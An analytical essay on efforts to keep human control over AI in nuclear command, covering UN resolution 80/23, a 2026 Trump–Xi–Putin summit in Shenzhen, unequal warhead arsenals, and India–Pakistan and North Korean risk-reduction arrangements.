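The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single country can block a resolution, but its resolutions on such matters do not bind its members. It first took up military AI in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a background page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). On 1 December 2025 it adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, on AI in nuclear command, control and communications.

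The resolution's first operative paragraph "demands" that, until nuclear weapons are totally eliminated, states maintain "human control and oversight" over these systems, including any that use AI. *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) gives the vote as 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear-weapon state abstained or voted against. The United States and Russia voted against.

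Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so at least 44 of the 53 states that voted against or abstained have none. Many of those without them were probably allies that rely on a nuclear power for protection.

The General Assembly also passed a general resolution on military AI with much wider support, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, according to a United Nations press release. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. China, Britain and France neither opposed it nor abstained, yet none of them supported the nuclear resolution. Their difficulty was therefore with the nuclear subject or the way that resolution treated it.

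Washington's objection to both texts had little to do with nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that, in the debate on the general resolution, the American delegation warned against a "global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under centralised control. The association thinks the American vote on the nuclear resolution followed from the same outlook, which also reflects President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI.

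The wording of Resolution 80/23 may give the nuclear powers another reason to hold back. It reaffirms that only the elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee safety and presents human control as an interim rule. The resolution therefore avoids seeming to legitimise a nuclear strike ordered by a human, which makes the rule acceptable to supporters of disarmament. But a nuclear power that votes for the resolution also endorses a demand made in the name of disarmament.

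The scope of the rule is also wider than anything China has accepted.

| Text | What humans must control | Who has accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Three-power working paper, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons | United States, Britain, France |
| Biden–Xi commitment, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | United States, China |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI | 118 states, none of them one of the five |

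Suppose an AI system interprets satellite data, concludes that an attack is under way and drafts three responses for the president, all of them nuclear. If the president picks one, that satisfies the 2024 commitment. It may breach the 2022 pledge, depending on whether an officer's glance at the data counts as "human involvement" in informing the decision. Compliance with resolution 80/23 would depend on whether anyone had real oversight of the system itself. The resolution comes closest to covering the likely mistake, but the governments that own such systems did not vote for it.

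*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, calls the resolution a cautious move towards risk reduction, limited by great-power rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The resolution's supporters can make silence more awkward for the nuclear powers by repeating their demand every year, but they cannot force those powers to describe what they do inside their command systems.

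### The Shenzhen summit

Trump, Xi and Putin met for an hour and a half in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. It was the first face-to-face meeting of the three countries' leaders.

Eight days earlier the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, had reported that the three governments were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. According to the Moscow Times' summary of that report, *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), officials had narrowed the agenda to subjects on which the three might agree. They had largely dropped the war in Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear weapons and were concentrating on guardrails for AI in nuclear command.

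The Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine adds details from the same article. One source thought AI would be a relatively simple first step because it required no drastic change in anyone's policy. Officials had also discussed a joint statement against nuclear war. Washington was pressing for tighter control of all three arsenals, and Beijing had offered to discuss nuclear transparency as a smaller alternative.

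The three governments also disagreed about the meeting's format and agenda. Beijing wanted each leader to read a prepared statement, while Washington wanted a freer exchange, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Vedomosti. The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but that China opposed putting it on the agenda (Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026)).

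The three presidents issued a short joint declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full. Its four points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear weapons. On nuclear weapons, the leaders repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The declaration does not mention AI, human control or nuclear command.

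The leaders discussed AI. According to the Russian news agency Prime, Putin said afterwards that everyone had broadly agreed that they needed to pay attention to certain uses of AI so that these would not threaten security. He did not say which uses. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention AI in his account of the meeting in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. summit a landmark to go down in history* (2026).

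None of the three governments has explained why the reported commitment did not appear. The newspaper's sources may have been too optimistic, or the negotiators may have run out of time. Russia is the most likely obstacle, since it had opposed the same subject at the review conference six months earlier and in the General Assembly. But the United States could also have preferred to leave the commitment out, because it had voted against resolution 80/23 and Trump's advisers were wary of anything that resembled global governance of AI.

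Trump also discussed AI with Xi and told NBC they had agreed that guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Neither the two-way nor the three-way meeting produced a published text on AI in nuclear command.

The promised dialogue on nuclear risks could cover military AI, since an AI error that caused a false alarm would plainly qualify. But the declaration names no delegations, topics or date, and Lotz (2026), in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, notes that it sets no timetable for negotiations. Wang promised continued coordination at the working level, while Putin said the leaders had not agreed to meet regularly in this format (Fakti.bg's *Putin Calls Meeting with Trump and Xi Productive and Makes Important Admission*).

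A vague mandate makes it easy to keep AI out of the nuclear talks. If American delegates raised it there, the Chinese side could answer that the two countries already have a dialogue on AI, which Bessent and He Lifeng lead. If someone raised nuclear command in that dialogue, the Treasury could answer that the subject belongs in the nuclear talks.

The leaders also committed to "maintaining strategic stability" without defining the term. American negotiators who use it narrowly will be outnumbered, since China and Russia both use it broadly. A broad definition would help anyone who wanted to discuss AI, but it would also let Beijing raise Taiwan and Moscow raise NATO.

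### Three unequal arsenals

Trump opened the meeting by saying that the three countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing nuclear arsenals, and he has wanted a three-way treaty since his first term. The United States wants China included because its arsenal is growing. When Sullivan spoke in 2023, the Pentagon thought China might deploy up to 1,500 warheads by 2035. Together with the 1,550 that New START allowed Russia, that would give the two countries more than 3,000 strategic weapons able to reach the United States, about twice what the treaty allowed Washington.

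China has consistently rejected three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. The table shows how some possible agreements would apply to the stockpiles that Kristensen and Korda estimated for January 2026.

| Arrangement | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Each cuts by half | 1,850 | 2,200 | 310 |
| Common ceiling of 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 620, with room for 380 more |
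| United States and Russia each cut 2,000, China stops building | 1,700 | 2,400 | 620 |

Equal percentage cuts would hurt China most, even though they look fair. If every country halved its arsenal, a surprise attack that destroyed 90 per cent of China's warheads would leave it with 31 instead of 62, and a missile defence system has a better chance of stopping 31. A common ceiling of 1,000 would require the United States to give up 2,700 warheads while China kept building.

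The last arrangement is close to one that Trump attributed to Beijing. On the morning of the summit he told Fox News that the Chinese would agree to stop if the United States reduced its arsenal by 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" to do. After such a cut, the United States would still have almost three times as many warheads as China, but Russia would have more than two and a half times as many as the United States unless it made the same cut. That makes China's terms hard for Washington to accept without Russia in the deal, and China will not accept the terms the United States usually proposes for a three-way agreement.

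Three-way parity is also a problem because Washington and Moscow might each insist on an arsenal at least as large as those of its two rivals combined. They cannot both have this while China has any nuclear weapons. If *A*, *R* and *C* are the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals, the two demands are *A* ≥ *R* + *C* and *R* ≥ *A* + *C*. Adding them gives *A* + *R* ≥ *A* + *R* + 2*C*, which is possible only if *C* is zero. Sullivan avoided this problem by saying that the United States did not need to outnumber its competitors' combined total to deter them, but a later administration could decide otherwise.

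In a five-power negotiation, Britain and France would add about 515 warheads to the American side. That would bring the three allies to roughly 4,200, close to the Russian total, and leave China facing an even larger group.

China showed small signs of flexibility in Shenzhen. Arms Control Today points out that Xi's statement did not repeat the usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China joins arms control. It did repeat China's call for the complete prohibition of nuclear weapons. As host, Xi may simply have left out an awkward demand. The reported offer to discuss transparency is potentially more important, because the Americans had asked for openness in 2023 and got very little. But Beijing could mean openness about its doctrine, such as its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and keep the size of its arsenal secret.

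### Whether warhead numbers matter for AI

A pledge on human control avoids the problem of unequal arsenals. Each of the three countries has a leader who can order a nuclear strike, and a promise to leave that decision to a person would constrain a leader with 620 warheads about as much as one with 4,400. Negotiators do not have to agree on a ratio, and no country has to reveal its arsenal. This is probably why officials preparing for Shenzhen saw AI as a promising topic.

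The value of a ban on AI-enabled cyberattacks against nuclear command would also depend little on how many warheads a country has. If such an attack had a 50 per cent chance of preventing a country from sending any launch order, the country would have a 50 per cent chance of being unable to retaliate, whether it had 620 warheads or 4,400. In practice, a larger force may have more separate communication lines, so the risk would not be exactly equal. All three countries would still gain from a ban, provided they believed the others would obey it.

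Arsenal size matters much more when AI helps to find missiles, because better tracking threatens the smallest arsenal most. A three-power discussion of tracking would therefore quickly turn to missile numbers and defences.

A third participant also limits what each government can safely say. If an American expert explained to a Chinese one how the United States checks a warning, Russia would hear it too, so each government could disclose only what it was willing to tell both of the others. Three-power talks are therefore better suited to general pledges and standard notices than to detailed discussion of how warning systems work.

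However, a three-way agreement would keep Russia from remaining the exception. In a crisis, an American leader who suspected that Russia had automated part of its response might feel pressed to act sooner. Other countries could not verify a Russian promise, but it would at least give Russian officers and officials a public standard to cite internally.

### The sceptics' reply

Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, thinks that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but insufficient, because governments have no agreed definitions, rules or means of holding one another to account. An algorithm might give commanders under pressure a menu of options that leaves out the less obvious peaceful ones. The leader would still make the decision, as every version of the pledge requires, but from an incomplete set of options.

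The sentence on nuclear war that all three presidents repeated in Shenzhen supports this doubt about general pledges, and a sentence on human control could be just as easy to sign. Russia endorsed the sentence on nuclear war in January 2022, invaded Ukraine a month later, and by 2023 its officials were regularly making vague threats to use tactical nuclear weapons.

The sceptics also doubt that AI can stay separate from the nuclear balance, since the fear of losing weapons in a first strike is a main reason for wanting fast, automated warning. Kimball therefore wants the nuclear powers to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation, and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Leaders would then have more time to decide and less need for machines to save them time. A forum of AI specialists could not negotiate these changes in nuclear doctrine.

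Some of his other proposals are less demanding. He suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. He also wants military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and independent auditors to check their practices. Audits are unlikely, since no nuclear power would let outsiders examine its command system. Reports are more realistic, and they could start with a list of tasks that each country has decided not to give to AI. The three governments could exchange these lists without agreeing on a ratio of warheads, although China and Russia would have to say more about their command systems than either has been willing to say in public.

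## India, Pakistan and China: talks where nuclear status is contested

India and Pakistan are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the five-power talks, and both declared themselves nuclear powers in 1998. Their officials last met to discuss nuclear risks in December 2012. India and China have no official dialogue on their nuclear forces. These governments would have to start strategic stability talks before they could add military AI to them.

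India and Pakistan have a few modest agreements and hotlines, some of which kept working in May 2025 while the two countries were firing missiles at each other.

### The Lahore memorandum and the agreements around it

In the 1980s Pakistan received information that India would attack its nuclear installations. The two governments responded with a 1988 agreement (NTI, *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*) in which each promised to refrain from "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation in the other country. It covers reactors, fuel plants, enrichment and reprocessing facilities, and stores of radioactive material. Every 1 January, each government gives the other the latitude and longitude of its sites.

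Nine months after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, their prime ministers met in the Pakistani city of Lahore and agreed on a much wider programme. Under the memorandum their foreign secretaries signed, included in NTI's *Lahore Declaration* (1999), the two sides would discuss their nuclear doctrines, announce ballistic missile tests, and report any accident or unexplained incident that could cause fallout or a nuclear war. They would also improve their military hotline and conclude an agreement on incidents at sea, as the United States and the Soviet Union had done in 1972. These measures were part of a "composite and integrated dialogue" that also covered terrorism and Kashmir, which both countries claim.

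Experts were supposed to work out the details by mid-1999. Instead, Pakistan sent forces into the Kargil district of Indian-administered Kashmir, and the two armies fought there from May to July. The dialogue resumed in 2004, and experts discussed nuclear doctrines at a meeting in New Delhi in August 2005. Militants from Pakistan attacked Mumbai in 2008, and according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the nuclear talks then stopped for four years.

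India and Pakistan agreed on three measures in the better years between Kargil and Mumbai. In 2004 they agreed on a hotline between their foreign secretaries. The following year they signed the *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles*, which requires each side to give at least three days' notice of a five-day period in which it will test a surface-to-surface ballistic missile. The launch site must be at least 40 kilometres from the border and the impact area at least 75 kilometres from it, and the missile may not cross the border. In 2007 they agreed to notify each other immediately of nuclear weapons accidents over their existing hotlines. They have not concluded the agreement on incidents at sea.

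The 2005 agreement leaves out cruise missiles, which fly under power all the way and can change course. A Pakistani embassy official told the Arms Control Association that its limits reflected reservations on both sides. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The accident caused no crisis, but the Indian foreign secretary did not use the hotline to explain, as the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) points out. Advance notice of cruise missile tests could not have prevented the accident, though Stimson thinks it would have made Pakistan better prepared for one.

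### What kept working in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 militants killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any involvement, and on 7 May India launched missile strikes that it called Operation Sindoor. Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025) reports that about 70 people died in four days of fighting. The two countries fired missiles deep into each other's territory for the first time since both acquired nuclear weapons, and they fought with armed drones across the border for the first time ever.

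Before the fighting began, Pakistan had claimed the right to suspend all its bilateral agreements with India. South Asian Voices (2025), a Stimson Center publication, noted that it was unclear whether this included the nuclear agreements. Yet Pakistan had issued an airspace warning for a missile test on 24 and 25 April, as the 2005 agreement requires.

| Arrangement | What it provides | During and after the conflict |
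|---|---|---|
| Non-attack agreement, 1988 | No attacks on nuclear installations, and a yearly exchange of lists | Neither side attacked a protected site, and they exchanged lists in January 2026 |
| Military operations hotline | Weekly calls, and urgent messages at any time | Both armies used it throughout and settled the ceasefire over it |
| Foreign secretaries' hotline, 2004 | Urgent contact between senior civilians | No reported use |
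| Missile test notices, 2005 | Three days' warning of ballistic missile tests | Pakistan gave an airspace warning before the fighting; the agreement does not cover missiles fired in combat |
| Accident notices, 2007 | Immediate report of a nuclear weapons accident | No reported accident |

The hotline that worked connects the two directors general of military operations, who are senior army officers. For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts and former officials from both countries, who said the armies had used the line consistently, whereas in some earlier crises it had gone unused because each side feared deception. The officers could not start a ceasefire themselves. They arranged the terms after their political leaders had decided to stop fighting, which the United States had pressed both governments to do. India says Pakistan asked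 for the ceasefire, and Pakistan says India offered it.

ThePrint's *India, Pakistan DGMOs agree to extend measures aimed at reducing border tensions* (2025) reported that the officers had extended the first understanding within days. They later agreed to move troops back to the positions held before 7 May.

Some of McClafferty's interviewees said the non-attack agreement had helped to keep the conflict below the nuclear threshold. The evidence for this is thin, because even without the agreement India had good reasons not to bomb a reactor upwind of its own cities. But the two governments have kept exchanging lists of nuclear installations under the agreement, and did so for the 35th year in a row on 1 January 2026, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026).

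India did suspend the Indus Waters Treaty, which had divided the rivers of the Indus basin since 1960 and had survived every earlier war. Leverage probably explains why India suspended the treaty while both countries kept exchanging lists of nuclear sites. Pakistan depends on water that flows through India, so suspending the treaty hurt Pakistan much more than India. If either side stopped sending its list, both would lose the same small reassurance, and the side that stopped would gain no leverage.

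Some of the other measures are weaker than they look. The accident agreement expires every five years unless both governments extend it. The extension announced in the Pakistani Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension* (2017) ran until 2022, and the agreement's status since then is unclear. Pakistan also complains that India does not announce tests of its submarine-launched missiles, although the 2005 agreement covers missiles launched at sea.

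The non-attack agreement also did not cover the most dangerous strike of the conflict. On 10 May India hit the Nur Khan airbase in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the body that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons. An airbase is not a nuclear installation under the agreement, even if nuclear-capable aircraft or missiles are nearby. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that India had not intended to strike a nuclear facility, but Pakistan could still have taken the strike as a sign that India was able to destroy its command system.

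### Pakistan's strategic restraint regime

Pakistan has long wanted a much broader bargain. In October 1998 it proposed a strategic restraint regime with three connected parts: limits on nuclear weapons and missiles, a balance of conventional forces, and a settlement of disputes, above all Kashmir.

Pakistan's military position explains the link between nuclear and conventional forces. India's army and defence budget are much larger, and Pakistan relies on nuclear weapons, including short-range ones, to deter an Indian invasion. If Pakistan limited its nuclear weapons while India kept all its tanks and aircraft, Pakistan would be less secure. Islamabad therefore sees linking the two as a fair trade, like the one between Soviet missiles and American defences in 1972.

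India has refused, mainly because it also has to deter China. A limit that looked fair between India and Pakistan could leave India too weak against China. By SIPRI's 2026 estimates, India has about 31 per cent as many warheads as China, and Pakistan has about 89 per cent as many as India. Neither government has announced a policy of keeping these ratios. If both wanted to, and China's stockpile grew from 620 to 1,000 warheads, India would want about 306 and Pakistan about 274. An agreement that held India at 190 would therefore become harder for New Delhi to accept as China's arsenal grew, even if Pakistan's did not.

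Conventional limits raise the same problem, because India can move aircraft and many of its troops between its borders with Pakistan and China. India also sees Pakistan's proposal as a way to protect Pakistan from retaliation for terrorist attacks. Indian leaders accuse Pakistan of sheltering militants behind its nuclear weapons, which they call "nuclear blackmail". Pakistan wants restraint talks to establish that its deterrent should stop India from using conventional force. India rejects this, though it does not deny that Pakistan has a deterrent.

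Pakistani commentators doubt that China is the real reason for India's position. Dawn's *Strategic sanity* (2026) argues that relations between India and China have improved a great deal since their leaders met in 2024. India has begun to send a submarine on patrol with nuclear warheads on board, after decades of storing its warheads and missiles separately. Indian strategists say the submarine is meant to deter China, while Islamabad believes it is also aimed at Pakistan.

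Both can be true, because a missile submarine can threaten either country. India's argument also does not depend on how good relations are in a given year, because relations can collapse in a week and a submarine takes many years to build.

### Why China will not hold nuclear talks with India

China regards nuclear talks with India as a question of India's nuclear status. In June 1998 the UN Security Council, with China's vote, passed resolution 1172, which called on India and Pakistan to stop their nuclear weapons programmes and recalled that neither could be a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chinese officials have cited the Security Council's position since then, for example after India tested a long-range missile in 2016. If China discussed stability between its nuclear forces and India's, it would be treating India's nuclear status as settled, though it says the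 treaty forbids that status.

China also has less need for such talks and would gain little, because its arsenal is much larger than India's and its nuclear planners worry mainly about the United States. India would gain recognition and information from them.

India will not accept limits with Pakistan alone because of China, China will not discuss nuclear weapons with India, and China rejects limits on its own forces while the American arsenal remains so much larger. In theory, three-way talks could avoid this problem. SIPRI (2021) collected proposals for South Asia from Chinese, Indian, Pakistani, Russian and American experts, some involving three or more countries. But India would then be negotiating with two neighbours that are friendly with each other, and China supplies Pakistan with weapons.

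China and India do talk regularly about their border, much of which they have not agreed on or marked. In a 1996 agreement they promised not to open fire within two kilometres of the line that separates their forces, and to keep combat aircraft at least ten kilometres from it. Diplomats meet through a working mechanism on border affairs, and local commanders meet at the border or use hotlines.

These arrangements did not prevent a clash in the Galwan valley in June 2020, in which at least 20 Indian and four Chinese soldiers died. But the soldiers fought mostly with clubs and stones and did not shoot. Senior commanders then met repeatedly to separate their forces, and in October 2024 the two governments agreed on new patrolling arrangements. China did not have to say anything about India's nuclear status to do any of this.

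India and China have already used their border channels to deal with a stray drone. In December 2017 an Indian surveillance drone lost contact with its operators and crossed into Chinese-held territory near Sikkim. India said its border troops had alerted the Chinese side, which replied with the drone's location. China publicly protested the violation of its airspace, but the dispute went no further. The drone was probably not very autonomous, but a report about a more autonomous one would need much the same information.

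### Indian and Pakistani positions on military AI

India and Pakistan are both adopting military AI quickly. India's armed forces probably used it to identify targets and predict Pakistani behaviour in May 2025, according to *The future in the present* (Bhattacharjya, 2026). General Upendra Dwivedi, the head of the Indian army, said in January 2026 that "we need AI practically everywhere". The following month Pakistan's air force held an exercise that combined crewed aircraft with strike drones.

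Pakistan called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2013 and wants a binding treaty that preserves human control. India prefers voluntary norms, says that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, and in 2023 voted against the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. These positions suit each country's circumstances, since Pakistan has less money for the technology and India does not want to give up a growing advantage.

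APLN's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, by the analyst Sahar Khan, finds one point of agreement, which is that neither government has shown support for letting machines decide to use nuclear weapons. It proposes four steps:

- Both governments would publicly reaffirm human control over nuclear launches.
- They would set up a channel for drone incidents, with procedures for working out who sent a drone.
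- Each military would adopt a "pause-and-verify" rule, so that automated air defences needed a second confirmation before attacking more targets during an unclear alert.
- They would informally agree not to conduct cyber operations against systems close to nuclear command.

In January 2024, South Asian Voices' *The Militarization of AI in South Asia* similarly suggested a code of conduct, Track 2 talks and a dedicated AI channel. The Center for International Strategic Studies (CISS), a Pakistani think tank, also wants confidence-building measures for AI. However, CISS's *South Asia's AI Arms Race* says AI is contributing to India's "increasingly offensive" doctrines, so an Indian official could easily conclude that the measures are meant to slow India down.

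If one side knew that the other's defences followed the pause-and-verify rule, it could try to make them pause by creating an unclear situation just before an attack. India and Pakistan both used drone swarms to probe and overwhelm each other's air defences in May 2025. Each military might still adopt the rule to protect itself against mistakes, but it would have good reason to keep the details secret, and then the rule would not reassure the other side.

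A gap in the 1988 agreement complicates the proposed limit on cyber operations. Stimson notes that the agreement's wording could cover cyberattacks on nuclear facilities, although its drafters did not have them in mind. But the agreement applies only to actions "aimed at" causing damage, so it might not apply if an autonomous program entered a reactor's network without orders and damaged it by mistake. The governments could fix this by adding a duty to report such accidents and help stop them.

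Extending the agreement to command centres and airbases would be much harder. Pakistan would have to say which sites mattered to its nuclear forces, and India could use that list in a war. India would also have to avoid attacking the listed bases, even if Pakistan's conventional aircraft were flying from them. Pakistan might then be tempted to list every important base.

### What each format would involve

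If India and Pakistan discussed AI in talks labelled nuclear, each would raise all its nuclear grievances. A recent meeting in London shows how quickly the subject can widen. Arab News' *Pakistan nuclear adviser warns India may be moving toward first-strike posture* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Mazhar Jamil, a retired officer who advises Pakistan's nuclear command, called at the meeting for dialogue and a crisis mechanism. He also asked other countries to reconsider the 2008 waiver that lets India buy civilian nuclear technology although it is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India would be very unlikely to attend AI talks where it had to defend that waiver.

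An umbrella format would be closer to the Lahore programme, with AI as one subject among several. The composite dialogue led to the 2005 and 2007 agreements, so this format can produce results when relations are good. But the dialogue has stopped after major attacks, and India now shows little interest in reviving it. Outlook India's *What India's Post Op-Sindoor Strategy Means For Pakistan* (2026) describes a policy that concentrates on deterrence, terrorism and Pakistan-held Kashmir and leaves less room for talks. Singh (2026), in *What's Driving India-Pakistan's Track-II Talks After Operation Sindoor*, reports that an unofficial channel has quietly reopened. Its participants could draft an AI measure, but the two governments would still need a way to adopt it.

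The easiest way would be to add a narrow item on military AI to the military operations hotline. Officers already speak on it every week and can send urgent messages at any time, according to Nukta, a Pakistani news site. They would need no new delegation and no agreed definition of strategic stability. The United States and China, by contrast, set up a separate AI track with new delegations in 2024.

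If an Indian surveillance drone lost contact with its operator and its software kept it on a stored route into Pakistan, Indian officers could send a standard form giving the time and place of the crossing, the type of drone, whether it was armed, and what its software would probably do next. At 150 kilometres an hour, the drone would take 12 minutes to reach an airfield 30 kilometres inside the border, so the message might arrive first. A cruise missile flying at one kilometre a second would take 30 seconds, so India could only explain the incident afterwards, although an explanation would have helped in 2022.

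The notices would be most useful in peacetime. If ten drones cross the border in a quiet month and five are malfunctions, an officer who receives a report of an accident has good reason to believe it. In May 2025, India claimed to have destroyed hundreds of drones. If 300 attacking drones and three stray ones crossed in one night, only about one in a hundred would be an accident, and the defenders would probably shoot at all of them even after a hotline notice. They might also suspect that the notice was a trick, since McClafferty found that both sides still worry about deception over the hotline.

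A more basic criticism is that drone accidents did not cause the 2025 conflict. It began with a massacre, and India's leaders now say they will answer any terrorist attack with strikes on Pakistan. Crisis Group therefore wants India to abandon that doctrine, Pakistan to enforce its ban on anti-India militant groups, and both to open a back channel between senior leaders. These steps matter more than a drone notice. But a notice would still be worth having while the two governments disagree about them, because it would remove one possible cause of escalation with almost no effort.

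A notice would not help with AI that could find Pakistan's mobile missiles or guide a strike on its command system. India is unlikely to discuss those uses without bringing up China, and Pakistan is unlikely to do so without bringing up India's conventional forces.

### North Korea

Opening strategic stability talks with North Korea would itself be a concession. The United States, South Korea and Japan have officially sought to remove the country's nuclear weapons, whereas stability talks would accept the weapons and try to make them less dangerous. Kim Jong Un, the North Korean leader, said in September 2025 that he would be willing to talk if Washington dropped its demand for denuclearisation. Perry World House sees no sign that he wants to slow down the development of nuclear-capable missiles and other delivery systems. Automation would be well worth discussing, because a North Korean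 law of 2022 calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's nuclear command. The government has not explained whether a person would still have to order the strike. A telephone line between North Korea's army and the American-led United Nations Command could carry a notice about a stray drone without implying recognition of the country's nuclear status, provided that North Korea answered, which it did not do from 2013 to 2018.
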